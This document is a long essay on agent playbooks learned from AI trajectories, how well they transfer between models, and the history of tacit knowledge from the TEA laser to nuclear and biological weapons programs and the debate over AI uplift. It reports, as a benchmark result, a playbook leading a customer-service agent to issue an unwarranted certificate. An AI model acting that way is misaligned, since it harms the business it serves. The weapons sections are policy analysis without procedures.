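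The results depend heavily on the choice of tasks. The researchers began with the 75 tasks, out of 94, that all four agents in their study could run on local machines. The excluded tasks often need more complicated environments and may be harder. MUSE-Autoskill then attempted each of the 75 without a skill, and wrote skills only for the 47 where it had a usable successful run to learn from. Hermes attempted those 47 with the skills, and the researchers scored the other 28 as zero.

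Scoring the uncovered tasks as zero understates how well the skills worked. On the 47 covered tasks, Hermes passed 59.0% without skills, 64.3% with human-written skills and 82.8% with skills from MUSE-Autoskill. But Hermes was repeating tasks that another agent had already solved, using that agent's notes, whereas the human authors had to write for a whole class of tasks. Lin, Li and colleagues inspected the skills and found no copied answers, though some contained file names, folder paths or numerical ranges from the original run.

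All four agents also ran on the same model, GPT-5.5, so the experiment tested transfer between harnesses. A different model might have more trouble with the same text.

Some agents' skills transferred better than others. Skills from Claude Code raised Hermes's score to 45.97%, while skills from Codex left it almost unchanged at 37.01%. Codex had also covered 47 tasks, so the number of skills each agent wrote doesn't fully explain the difference. MUSE-Autoskill's skills were by far the longest, with a median of 310 lines against 128 for Codex, and the extra length covered file formats, known failures and ways to check the result.

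A skill written from a single run can also include steps that worked only by chance. In one task, the agent controls the temperature in a simulated building. MUSE-Autoskill succeeded in 80% of its attempts without a skill and in 20% with the skill it had written. The skill contained a calibration routine that suited the random noise in the original run but sometimes produced unstable settings in later runs. More runs of the same task would probably have exposed the problem.

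On SkillLearnBench, a separate benchmark with several versions of each task, the benefit was much smaller. The skills MUSE-Autoskill wrote raised its score from 43% to 48%, while human-written skills raised it to 72%. As on SkillsBench, tasks for which the agent failed to write a skill counted as zero, which explains part of the gap.

### New tasks and different models

In *Trace2Skill*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026) split 400 spreadsheet problems into two halves, one for writing a skill and the other for testing it. An agent attempted the first half, and copies of the same model read the runs one at a time, each proposing changes to the skill. The model then merged the proposals, favoring changes that several runs supported.

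The larger of their two models, Qwen3.5-122B, solved 27.7% of the test problems without a skill and 48.3% with Anthropic's official spreadsheet skill. It solved 69.8% after revising that skill based on its own runs. With a skill it had drafted from general knowledge, it solved 26.2%, which rose to 40.2% after revision. The original draft did not help, as SkillsBench would predict, but experience made it useful. These gains are much better evidence of learning than gains on a second attempt at the same tasks would be.

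The skills also helped other models. Qwen3.5-35B, a smaller model, revised the official skill based on its own runs, and the larger model then solved 55.0% of the problems using that revision. This was more than it solved with the official version, but much less than with its own revision. Models from other families, Gemma and GPT-5.5, also did better with skills from the Qwen models.

The largest gain that Ni and colleagues report is 57.65 points, which came when the larger model answered questions about Wikipedia tables using a skill the smaller model had written from spreadsheet problems. The same skill raised the larger model's score on the spreadsheet test by only one point, and lowered it by 7.7 points on one measure for a wider set of spreadsheet problems. The official skill had already raised the score on the Wikipedia questions from 21.5% to 74.7%. The model was probably making a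 basic mistake with these tables that either skill could correct, so the gain may reflect one useful instruction more than a broad transfer of expertise.

In mathematics, where the larger model already solved 91% of the test problems, the skills it wrote added two to four points, and one of the smaller model's skills lowered the score by one point. Playbooks help less where a model is already good and has little trouble with tools or formats.

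In this study, using failed runs alone improved the official skill by 17.5 points for the larger model, whereas failure-only skills always did harm in the experiments by Jiang and colleagues. The difference is probably due to how each team treated the failures. In Trace2Skill, the model examining a failed run can open the files, compare the output with the correct answer and test a possible fix. It discards any failure it cannot explain. Jiang and colleagues gave the writing model only the records of the runs. To learn from a failed run, the writer also needs a way to find out what would have been right.

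### Mixed results in customer service

Lin, Sun and Zhang (2026) ran the most careful test of transfer in *When Do Prompt-Side Agent Playbooks Transfer?*. They had two strong models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, write short playbooks from the runs of weaker models, focusing on tasks that the weaker model had always or sometimes failed. They then put each playbook, unchanged, into the prompts of other models.

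Their first setting was ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. When the models always chose the most probable next token, playbooks improved results in 31 of 32 combinations of playbook, model and set of rooms. In the best result, a playbook based on the runs of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, raised the success rate of the larger Qwen3-32B by 23.6 points in rooms that hadn't featured in those runs. In a separate comparison, the same playbook beat a prompt of similar length that contained five successful examples, by 72.3% to 61.5%.

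Even here, a small change of settings could reverse the effect. That playbook had raised the success rate of Qwen2.5-7B in familiar rooms by 6.9 points, but it lowered the rate by 16.0 points when tokens were chosen with a little randomness. The small model got stuck much more often and reached the limit of 50 steps in 79.8% of its attempts, while larger models were less affected.

The second setting was TAU2-Bench, which simulates customer service for airlines, shops and telephone companies. Lin, Sun and Zhang tested 135 routes, each consisting of one playbook, one receiving model and one type of service. At the usual 5% threshold, about seven of the 135 would seem significant by chance even if no playbook had any effect, so they applied a correction that required much stronger evidence for each route. Only one route passed, in which a telecom playbook improved a smaller model's performance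 on telecom tasks by 9.69 points.

The playbooks may still have had small effects on the other 134 routes, because each route had too few tasks to detect such effects reliably. When the researchers pooled the routes within one family of models, playbooks worked better in the type of service they came from than in the other two, by 1.72 points on average. That advantage is statistically detectable but much smaller than the gains in the household simulation.

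Some playbooks seem to have hurt performance. With a telecom playbook, a small model's success rate on airline tasks fell from 15.6% to 8.7%. In one of those tasks, the playbook led the agent to send the customer an unwarranted certificate, and success fell from 62% to 12%. An airline playbook lowered a larger model's success rate on retail tasks from 72.4% to 60.8%. Neither overall drop is statistically significant after the strict correction for testing all 135 routes, though the retail drop is significant under a less strict version.

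The extra text in the prompt probably didn't cause the harm. For three routes, the researchers wrote placebo playbooks of the same length and layout, but with general advice instead of specific procedures, and success rates changed little. Wrong instructions seem to be worse than uninformative ones because a capable agent will follow them.

A playbook from another model's runs sometimes helped an agent as much as one from its own. On airline tasks, the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 succeeded 21.3% of the time without a playbook, 33.1% with one from its own runs, 37.5% with one from a smaller model's runs, and 23.1% with one from a larger model's runs. On retail tasks, the playbook from the larger model's runs did slightly better than the others. These comparisons are exploratory, but they don't support the idea that the best playbook always comes from the most capable agent's runs.

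### When a playbook is likely to transfer

A playbook is most likely to help another agent when that agent does nearly the same work under nearly the same conditions, including the harness it runs in. In the larger version of SkillsBench, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 43.0% of the time without skills in the Claude Code harness and 42.1% in OpenHands. With the same curated skills, it passed 61.2% of the time in Claude Code but 53.1% in OpenHands.

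The size of the context window can also affect how well a playbook transfers. Lin, Sun and Zhang took a web research playbook from an agent with a 32,000-token limit and gave it to a model with a 128,000-token limit. That model's average number of searches per question rose from 5.9 to 15.7, and it often repeated the same query. Its accuracy improved on some measures but not on others.

A playbook only helps a model that can use it. Anthropic's spreadsheet skill helped the larger model in the Trace2Skill study a lot, but it cut the smaller model's score from 19.0% to 9.7%. On SkillsBench, the weakest of the 18 combinations gained only 4.1 points from curated skills, although some weaker models with skills beat stronger models without them. Models that already do well may have little to gain, so models of middling ability often benefit most.

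How an author writes a playbook also affects how well it works. Li and colleagues found that skills of short or medium length raised pass rates by about 20 points, while the longest added only 0.7 points, though just five tasks had skills that long. MUSE-Autoskill's long skills did well, which suggests that length does little harm if the text consists of specific steps and checks. When curated skills lowered the pass rate, it was usually because they recommended a single method and gave no guidance on when to use a simpler one.

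Most public skills are worse than the ones researchers test. Li and colleagues rated skills on a 12-point scale for completeness, clarity, specificity and examples. Public skills averaged 6.2, and those in the benchmark averaged 10.1. Zhang, Chen and colleagues found that many public skills also don't say when to use them, which an agent needs to know to avoid using a telecom playbook for an airline task. The average public skill will probably help less and do harm more often than the benchmark results suggest.

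Testing a playbook on only a few of a new agent's tasks can give misleading results. When Lin, Sun and Zhang gave their web-research playbook to Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model made an average of 0.26 more tool calls per question in a small first test. On the larger set of questions that followed, it made 4.86 more, an increase equal to about three and a half times its usual number of calls.

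## How much of an expert's skill can be written down?

The agents in these experiments worked entirely on a computer. Earlier attempts to write down expertise involved people, many of whom worked with their hands, and had less encouraging results.

### Laboratories that had only the papers

The best-known case is the TEA laser, a gas laser that runs at ordinary atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defense laboratory got the first one working in 1968 and kept it secret until announcing it in 1970. In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) traced how the skill of building one reached Britain. He interviewed scientists at seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to, and at the five North American laboratories that took part in the transfer. The case suited his question because it was easy to tell whether a laser worked.

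Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even when those included unpublished drafts and internal reports. Several had tried. The laboratories that learned to build one had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had sent someone to work there. Collins also twice heard of people who had failed to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built a laser.

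Some of the authors weren't trying to write the skill down, so this is weaker evidence than it looks that nobody could. The early articles were mainly claims to have been first. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article always contains enough to prove its authors did the work, but never enough for a reader to repeat it. Some scientists also withheld information from visitors by answering every question truthfully but volunteering nothing, so a visitor who didn't know what to ask learned little.

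The experts also didn't know which details mattered. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. Another laboratory found such machining impossible. A third filed its electrodes roughly to shape, a fourth used lengths of aluminum banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimated that the misunderstanding wasted perhaps six months and £2,000.

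In the Physics Today interview *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins gave another example. Someone building a laser from a circuit diagram would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench. The wire to the top electrode was then too long for the laser to work, because a long wire resists sudden changes in current. Anyone who had visited another laboratory built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

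One sentence about keeping the wire short would have prevented that mistake. Much of the missing knowledge was therefore what Collins later called relational, meaning that someone could have explained it once someone had worked it out. The study shows that the papers of the time weren't enough, and that visitors picked up things their hosts didn't know they were teaching. The study is weaker evidence that no text could be enough.

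By 1974, a more detailed article included scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, and an American university laboratory was using it to build a laser. Its scientists began by telephoning the authors to check the tolerances. In a later summary, which the blog Commoncog quotes, Collins wrote that scientists who relied only on published papers failed even when the papers were that detailed.

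Russian physicists measured how slowly vibrations die away in sapphire, but no one in the West managed to repeat the measurements until 1999, about 20 years later. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) attributes at least part of the delay to tacit knowledge.

### Knowledge that nobody had paid to write down

The economists Cowan, David and Foray (2000), in *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness*, thought their colleagues were using the word "tacit" too loosely. According to Kimble's *Knowledge management, codification and tacit knowledge*, they divided knowledge into what people have put into words, what they could put into words but haven't, and what they cannot. They set the last group aside as "not very interesting" and concentrated on know-how that people could write down. In their view, whether people write it down depends on the perceived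 costs and benefits.

Cowan and colleagues also argued that observers often mistake familiar knowledge for tacit knowledge. Researchers who know their manuals by heart stop opening them, and a visitor who sees no manual in use may conclude that none exists. They believed that many studies of tacit knowledge had made this error. It doesn't seem to explain the laser case, though, because the builders were still discovering which details mattered, so a manual could hardly have contained them.

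Cowan and Foray (1997), in *The Economics of Codification and the Diffusion of Knowledge*, divide the work of writing down know-how into building a model, creating a language and composing the message. For example, before anyone can write a recipe's instruction on how wet bread dough should be, someone has to work out that wetness matters, and cooks need a shared word for the right consistency. Kimble adds the work of upkeep, since each new entry has to fit with the old ones. The whole process is much easier where people already share a vocabulary.

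*Why all this fuss about codified and tacit knowledge?*, a reply to the economists, objects that facts about the world differ from skills, and that people can rarely codify a whole body of knowledge without losing some of it. Two of the three economists, David and Foray, had already conceded much of this in *Economic Fundamentals of the Knowledge Society* (2001), where they write that codification only "partially" replaces the person who holds the knowledge. In their examples, a recipe partly makes up for an absent grandmother, and a user's manual doesn't give a young technician the ability to run a machine but does reduce the cost of acquiring it.

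Both sides accept that some expertise is lost when it is written down, but they disagree about how much of the rest is worth recording. Steinmueller points out in *Economics of knowledge codification* that the boundary between tacit and codifiable knowledge moves as the tools for codifying knowledge improve.

### Interviewing experts for their rules

In the 1970s and 1980s, computer scientists tried to write expertise down by building expert systems, programs that reach conclusions by applying rules such as "if these symptoms are present, suspect this disease". MYCIN, developed at Stanford University, used several hundred such rules to recommend treatments for bacterial infections. Engineers got the rules by interviewing specialists, which took so long that Edward Feigenbaum, a founder of the field, called acquiring knowledge its bottleneck.

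A specialist's first answers tended to be textbook rules without the exceptions. When the engineer programmed these rules and the program got a case wrong, the specialist saw the mistake at once and only then mentioned the exception. Each new rule could also interfere with the existing ones, so the engineer had to recheck them.

People are also bad at identifying the reasons for their own judgments. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977 that shoppers choosing among four identical pairs of stockings strongly favored the pair on the far right. None of the shoppers mentioned its position when asked for their reasons. An expert explaining a diagnosis may also sincerely give the wrong reasons for it.

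The interviews show that questioning people is a slow way to collect know-how, but they don't show that most of it was impossible to state. Specialists could often state an exception once they saw a failed case. An agent sees failed cases all the time, in the form of error messages.

Autor (2014), in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*, used the difficulty of writing down tacit skills to explain which tasks computers had taken over. Programmers could automate bookkeeping because they understood its rules, but they could not automate breaking an egg over a bowl or writing a persuasive paragraph, because nobody could state the rules for those. Autor also thought that automating part of a job usually makes the remaining human skills more valuable.

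He described two ways around the problem. One is to simplify the surroundings so that a machine needs less judgment. Kiva's warehouse robots, for example, only carried shelves across a level floor, and people still handled the goods. The other is machine learning, in which a program learns from many examples. It can learn to recognize chairs this way, though nobody can give a definition that covers every chair.

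Language models now routinely write persuasive paragraphs, so machine learning has gone much further than Autor expected in 2014. But like AlphaGo, they may not be able to put their skill into words for someone else to use.

### The record an agent leaves anyway

An agent that works in software acts only through text and commands, so its trajectory contains every action it took, including Dana's useless password reset, and every result it received. Nobody has to interview the agent, which is a large advantage over earlier ways of collecting know-how. Kimble recounts that Xerox's first attempts captured how the company thought employees should do their work and missed what they actually did, which later proved vital.

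Agents also change the costs that Cowan and Foray described. Writing the message now costs very little, as SkillGen showed. The language mostly exists already, because commands, files and error messages have names. Building the model, which means finding out which steps matter, still takes work, so the better systems repeat tasks, compare successes with failures and reject most of their own edits.

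The old economic reason for leaving know-how unwritten is therefore much weaker for software tasks with quick, reliable tests. It still applies where a trial takes weeks, or where nobody can agree on what a good result is. Playbooks also still need upkeep, since one written for a website may stop working when the owner redesigns the site.

A trajectory also leaves out conditions that the agent never checked. An installation might succeed only because the computer already had a certain program on it, and a playbook that omits this would fail on a machine without it, much like a laser with its capacitor on the bench. Unlike the laser builders, a software engineer can copy the whole environment, change one thing and run the task again.

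The record also covers only the agent's part in the work. In the support-ticket example, it shows that M. Okafor approved the request after 40 minutes, but not what Okafor considered first. If the approval depended on knowing that Dana's new manager was trustworthy, that judgment is still known only to Okafor.

Even when writing down know-how takes little effort, firms still have a reason to keep it secret, because competitors can easily copy it once it is on paper. Employees have a similar worry about being replaced. Chen (2026) reported in MIT Technology Review's *Chinese tech workers are starting to train their AI doubles* that bosses were encouraging staff to document their workflows so that agents could take over some of the tasks. Internet Policy Review's *When workers become 'skills'* cites reports by the Chinese news outlet Caixin that some firms had used former employees' chat histories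 and documents to train AI replacements.

In an experiment reported in *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill* (Lee, 2026), knowledge workers decided whether to let other people or AI systems reuse materials they had written. They thought mostly about being helpful when the user would be a person, but worried about losing control and being replaced when it would be an AI system. An agent has no job to protect, and whoever holds its trajectories can decide whether to turn them into playbooks.

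### What the reader has to supply

Even a complete record needs a reader who can make sense of it. Kimble describes an objection by the scholar Paul Duguid that if a text needs a second text to explain it, the second may need a third, and so on. People avoid this endless chain because they have learned things that no longer need explaining.

Training lets language models escape it in a similar way. An agent can follow the instruction "Check whether {employee} is in the group" because its training already covered what a group is and how to look one up. The playbook can be five lines long because the model supplies the rest. This fits what Jiang and colleagues found, that skills mostly organized what an agent could already do and rarely added a missing fact.

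It also means that the same text can be complete for one reader and inadequate for another, as Anthropic's spreadsheet skill was for a larger and a smaller model. Someone who has never used a command line might need several pages of explanation to carry out an instruction that an agent follows easily, while an experienced administrator might need only the line about waiting for approval. A playbook's success with agents is therefore weak evidence that it would help a human beginner.

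### Does the agent know why it succeeded?

A trajectory shows what an agent did before it succeeded, but not which steps caused the success. The model that writes the playbook has to infer this, and its explanation can be convincing even when it is wrong.

Miles Turpin and colleagues demonstrated the problem in language models in 2023. When the correct answer to every sample question was option A, the models became more likely to choose A on new questions. Their written reasoning supported the answer without mentioning the pattern, much as the shoppers justified their choice of stockings.

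Something similar can happen in a playbook. When MUSE-Autoskill wrote instructions for controlling a building's temperature, it included a calibration routine that had worked by luck.

A wrong explanation isn't always harmful. One of the TEA laser's developers told Collins that he had four conflicting theories of how the device worked, but he could still build lasers. A wrong explanation causes problems when conditions change and the reader has to decide which steps are essential. The laboratory that gave up on its electrodes had the right equations but misjudged how precisely it had to follow them.

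Experiments can separate useful steps from merely plausible ones. A researcher can delete one instruction, or replace it with a reasonable alternative, and have agents repeat the task many times. If the success rate doesn't change, that instruction probably wasn't the reason for the original success. Lin, Sun and Zhang did something similar with whole playbooks, replacing them with general advice of the same length. SkillOpt tests small groups of edits, but it checks only whether the score rises, so it can keep a good instruction whose stated reason is false.

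### Which kinds of tacit knowledge can a playbook hold?

Agents can probably codify much of the *relational* knowledge involved in computer work, which is knowledge that someone could explain but hasn't. During their runs, they encounter the refusals, odd settings and forgotten steps that experts don't think to mention. They can't record facts that never came up in a run or that someone withheld from them.

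The best evidence would come from readers who have no contact with the author, work on new tasks in a different organization, and do better with the playbook than with ordinary documentation. The spreadsheet experiments by Ni and colleagues partly meet this standard because they used new problems and other models, but they covered only one kind of work and didn't test the skills in a working office.

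Playbooks can do much less for *somatic*, or bodily, knowledge. An agent's command-line trajectory contains nothing about how dough feels. A text can still tell a baker what temperature to aim for, and a thermometer can replace some of the feel. This substitution, Autor's first way around Polanyi's paradox, makes the baker's task easier but leaves the old skill unwritten. To show that a text had conveyed bodily skill, researchers would have to give it to beginners and judge the bread they make, because scores on a baking quiz would reveal very little about that skill.

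*Collective* knowledge is the hardest to judge. According to Taber's (2013) review of Collins's book, Collins locates it in society, and individuals draw on a shared stock. His example was knowing how to speak a language, which language models now do fluently. They learned to do so from an enormous amount of other people's writing, without anyone spelling out the rules. A playbook doesn't contain this ability and relies on its reader to have it.

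A playbook can only describe one group's standards at a particular time. Jones notes in *Agent Skills* that an agent doesn't automatically know a team's process or what the team considers a good result, so people on the team have to explain both. Their explanation will miss some cases and go out of date as their habits change.

In a fair test, members of a group would judge how unusual cases were handled without knowing whether a colleague or an agent with the group's playbook had handled them. Researchers would repeat the test a year later without updating the playbook. If the members still couldn't tell the agent's work from a colleague's, Collins's doubts about making this kind of knowledge explicit would look much weaker, although the researchers would also have to show that the agent did worse without the playbook.

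## Has scarce know-how held back dangerous weapons?

A laboratory that can't copy someone else's laser loses some money and a few months, but its failure to copy a weapon may leave the rest of the world better off. Scholars have found many failed attempts to copy weapons, and several conclude that missing know-how has been a serious barrier to nuclear and biological weapons. Critics answer that people have overestimated the barrier, and that AI models can now describe much of the know-how that used to be missing.

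### The bomb that was supposed to be easy

In 1995, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie and his colleague Graham Spinardi argued that the world could forget how to make nuclear weapons. The usual view was that it could not, because the physics is in textbooks. *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper summary of their research, explains their argument that a bomb also takes practical skill, which dies with the people who have it unless they train successors. They argued that after perhaps two generations without any weapons work, engineers would have to invent the bomb again.

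Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes a definition of tacit knowledge that includes both knowledge that hasn't been written down and knowledge that can't be. The history doesn't always show which kind a weapons program lacked.

Their full study, reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, begins with the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised his friend Edward Teller not to join it, saying that designing a bomb would be easy once the nuclear material was available. Robert Oppenheimer, the future director, thought that about three experienced theorists and about as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory had room for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later, its technical staff numbered about 3,000.

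Most of the unexpected work was engineering, but some came from a gap in the physics. In 1944, the laboratory had to abandon one of its planned designs because material from the new reactors behaved differently from the tiny samples physicists had studied. Once someone had measured this difference, anyone with access to the report could read about it.

MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of the American weapons laboratories. The designers insisted that their computer programs, some up to a million lines long, didn't replace human judgment. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a 2013 article in a CIA journal, Dennis reports that it takes roughly ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a good weapons designer. Even at the height of the Cold War, the United States had only about 50 people with this level of skill.

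The designers had a motive for stressing the importance of judgment, since they acquired it partly through nuclear tests and many of them opposed a test ban. But the minority who favored a ban didn't deny that tacit knowledge mattered, and neither did the laboratories' computer specialists. A more serious limitation is that most of the interviewees had worked only on sophisticated weapons, so their experience may not apply to crude ones.

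### Copying a bomb from its plans

Countries that came later could start from what the Americans had learned, at least in principle. MacKenzie and Spinardi compared how they fared:

| Program | What it started with | Time to first test |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | A detailed description of the American design, from a spy | 4 years |
| Britain | Scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, and a manual they wrote from memory | 5 years |
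| France | Apparently no earlier design to copy | About 6 years |
| China | Soviet training and equipment, but little help with the weapon itself | About 9 years |

All four took longer than the original Manhattan Project. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, said that the stolen information "did not lessen substantially the volume of experimental work". He had asked for 70 people but needed many times that number. The British planned an atomic research establishment with fewer than 400 staff, but by 1952 their program employed more than 5,000, not counting industrial workers. They had meant to copy the American bomb exactly but changed the design twice.

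Pakistan reportedly received the detailed design of a bomb that China had already tested, but still needed several years to master it. One American official said that a cookbook design "doesn't mean that you can make a cake on the first ...".

Even American weapons designers had trouble building on earlier American work. When the United States opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, in 1952, its designers could read everything that Los Alamos had written down. Their first two tests failed, and one didn't knock down the tower that held the device. Dennis blames their lack of tacit skill, but he also mentions that they were trying entirely new kinds of design, so inexperience may explain only part of the failure.

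The times in the table are hard to interpret. They include the years each country spent making nuclear material, so nobody knows how long the bomb alone would have taken. Some of the missing knowledge may also have been ordinary written knowledge from metallurgy or engineering that the physicists didn't have. MacKenzie and Spinardi raise both points, and add that three of the four countries that went on to build a hydrogen bomb took that second step faster than the United States had. In their newspaper article, they concede that people willing to take short cuts might put together a crude nuclear device reasonably quickly.

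Every program in the table also eventually succeeded. Dennis calls the lack of tacit knowledge a "show slower" and not a "show stopper", which fits the nuclear record well. A delay can still be valuable because it gives other governments time to notice a program and respond. South Africa's program was small and secret, yet American intelligence followed it in reasonable detail.

### Three physicists and a library

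In 1964, the US laboratory at Livermore tested how far people could get without secrets by asking recent physics graduates with no weapons background to design a nuclear bomb from unclassified sources. Officials were worried about which country would get the bomb next, the "Nth country", so the project became known as the Nth Country Experiment. It ran from May 1964 to April 1967, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019). Three physicists took part in all.

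The managers tried hard to keep the laboratory's own tacit knowledge out of the experiment. According to the National Security Archive (2025), which has published the declassified records, the physicists could communicate with the committee overseeing them only in writing. The managers feared that a raised eyebrow might give something away.

The work was supposed to take one year and took almost three. The final design apparently had enough engineering detail for a machine shop to make the device. James Frank, a veteran weapons designer at the laboratory, told the physicists afterwards that it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of about the same order as the Hiroshima bomb.

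Frank doubted that just any three physicists could have done it, since the laboratory had chosen the participants from the top quarter of American physics PhDs. They could use its computers and library. Unlike the scientists at Los Alamos, they also knew from the start that a bomb was possible, and they could draw on twenty years of published research. Even so, they saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without a test.

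No one built the physicists' bomb, either. They assumed that the imaginary country had reactors, processing plants and workshops, with several hundred employees. The experiment is good evidence that talented people can design a basic nuclear weapon without learning from someone who has done it before. Wigner may therefore have been roughly right about designing a bomb, although he was wrong about building one. The experiment didn't test whether the physicists could solve the practical engineering problems that had troubled Los Alamos, the Soviet Union and Britain.

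### Biological programs with documents and money

Nuclear weapons need rare material that governments can guard. Biological weapons don't depend on material that is so hard to make, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2015) argues in *Barriers to Bioweapons* that the main difficulty has been expertise and organization. The book covers programs run by the United States, the Soviet Union, Iraq, South Africa and the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo. These programs rarely produced the expected results, however much money went into them.

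Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's most telling example is a Soviet anthrax weapon that a Russian institute had designed and a plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, was supposed to manufacture. According to her article *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs, the plant received extensive written protocols and samples, but its staff couldn't make the weapon until some of the designers came to work beside them. Adapting the process to the plant then took three more years of experiments, bringing the whole effort to five years, and the finished weapon differed from the original. A Soviet smallpox weapon also went into production only with the help of its designers on site.

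These programs had problems besides missing know-how. In a collection of reviews of the book, Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016) describe an American program with poor coordination, repeated reorganizations and low priority. Soviet scientists worked under rigid central planning and secrecy, and some faked results. A well-run program with the same documents might have done better. Even so, the Soviet Union produced enormous stocks of several agents, so these obstacles didn't stop a superpower willing to keep funding the work.

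In *Barriers to bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) found the same constraints in the smaller programs of South Africa and Aum Shinrikyo. She argued that secrecy makes them worse because people who are hiding can't share what they know freely. For example, members of a secret group who are kept apart to avoid detection can't learn from one another.

Kathleen Vogel, then at Cornell University, studied how American analysts judge such programs. Georgia Tech's announcement of a talk on her book *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* lists her cases: Soviet anthrax, two experiments in synthetic genomics, and Iraq's supposed mobile weapons laboratories, which turned out not to exist. In a 2013 talk that Patel summarizes, Vogel argued that analysts focus on codified knowledge and forget the tacit knowledge that a weapon also requires.

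Adalja (2015), in *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?*, writes that when he gave talks on the feasibility of biological weapons, someone in the audience would almost always ask why there had never been a large attack. He had no answer he found satisfactory until he read Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book. Scarce know-how is a plausible explanation. Another is that very few groups have wanted such a weapon, and the absence of attacks is consistent with both.

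### Brent and McKelvey's argument

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a paper for the research institute RAND, argue that this history has made people complacent. Their argument has five premises:

1. Assessments of AI models assume that making a biological weapon requires tacit knowledge from hands-on experience.
2. People without formal training have nevertheless completed very demanding technical projects.
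3. Scientists have already documented how to construct dangerous viruses, so text can convey this kind of work.
4. Success in such a project depends on a set of "elements of success", such as acquiring materials and carrying out procedures, and words can describe each of them.
5. Language models can supply those words accurately.

They conclude that nobody should rely on a lack of tacit knowledge for protection, and that existing models can guide a motivated user. They also criticize the benchmarks that AI companies use.

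The second premise rests mainly on the case of Anders Breivik, a Norwegian ultranationalist who built a bomb in 2011. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity*, a 2026 commentary from the University of Virginia, summarizes Brent and McKelvey's chapter on him. Breivik had no real scientific training, relied heavily on the internet, and took the bomb from first idea to working device himself. Brent and McKelvey assert that this process was more complex than the relevant laboratory work in biology.

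For the fifth premise, they talked with three 2024 models about one laboratory task and judged the guidance accurate. Newer models are much stronger, so this premise is probably easier to defend now.

The conclusion also assumes that a reader can act on an accurate description. Brent and McKelvey's evidence from the models consists of answers and includes no work by a beginner who followed them. According to the commentary, they hold that knowledge stops being tacit once someone puts it into words. But reading a description of a skill, such as riding a bicycle, doesn't give the reader that skill.

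### The reply from Georgetown

One of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's objections to this line of argument, in the Georgetown article, is that no protocol works everywhere. Water, equipment, supplies and staff differ between laboratories, so someone has to adapt the written procedure to each laboratory, as the staff at Stepnogorsk did for three years.

Beginners also can't tell good guidance from bad. AI-generated protocols can contain critical errors that an expert might catch but a beginner would miss. Even flawless instructions don't teach manual skill. Experts can make better use of a model's advice, but they still have to test it in the laboratory.

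She also thinks that people who expect AI to remove the barrier define tacit knowledge too narrowly, as a collection of tips that someone could write down. She accepts that some of it is, but a skilled person may also do something essential without being aware of it, and a colleague may pick it up without noticing either. Teams have knowledge that no single member holds, and it tends to disappear when the team breaks up. Finally, turning a dangerous organism into a weapon involves production, storage and delivery. Each requires different skills, and a text that helps with the first stage may be of no use for the rest.

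Ben Ouagrham-Gormley expects new technologies, including AI, to demand new expertise, according to George Mason University (2024), where she teaches. They often do at first, but the demand may not last. Dennis gives the example of a common method for copying DNA, which once worked only in laboratories that had a technician with "golden hands". Later, manufacturers built the skill into a machine that any laboratory could buy. In 2016, Eden and colleagues were already asking whether Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's findings would hold for new gene-editing tools.

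Recent expert reviews fall between the two sides. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that general-purpose AI can provide some kinds of tacit knowledge. An earlier update, the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, warned that skills which have historically been barriers to weapons development "may become more diffused".

### Which premises does history support?

History suggests that documents alone are often not enough to build dangerous weapons. Soviet physicists with stolen plans, British scientists with a manual they had written themselves, and trained staff at Stepnogorsk all had to redo a great deal of work. These were capable people with government money, so a beginner would presumably struggle more.

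It gives less support to the stronger claim that the missing knowledge *couldn't* be written down. The designers who came to Stepnogorsk may have contributed some things they could have put in the protocol if they had known anyone needed to be told. The Nth Country Experiment also gives reason to doubt the claim, at least for design, because the physicists worked out from public sources much of what people had assumed only insiders knew.

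The two sides agree more than they seem to about local adaptation. According to the University of Virginia commentary, Breivik's notes make clear that following instructions wasn't enough, and that he had to choose between alternatives and deal with unexpected problems. His case shows that an untrained person can sometimes manage this work alone.

The claim that beginners can't judge guidance is also only partly right, because a beginner who can't spot a mistake in the instructions may still notice that the result doesn't work and try something else. This is easiest when failure is quick and obvious, as it was for the people building lasers. It is much harder when a trial takes weeks or when a failed result looks like a success. Brent and McKelvey's case for beginners would be stronger if they showed that feedback in biology is good enough to learn from.

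They also depend on success in one field predicting success in another, and Aum Shinrikyo is a possible counterexample. The sect killed people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, but its attempts at biological attacks caused no known deaths. Its skill in chemistry evidently didn't carry over to biology, although it may also have failed for other reasons, such as bad management.

One success is enough to refute the claim that no untrained person can complete a difficult weapons project. It can't show how often such people succeed, because Brent and McKelvey chose Breivik for having succeeded, and most people who try and fail never become known. But even a low success rate can matter. Suppose that 200 untrained people attempted something similar and each had a 1% chance. The chance that at least one of them succeeded would be

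*1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%*

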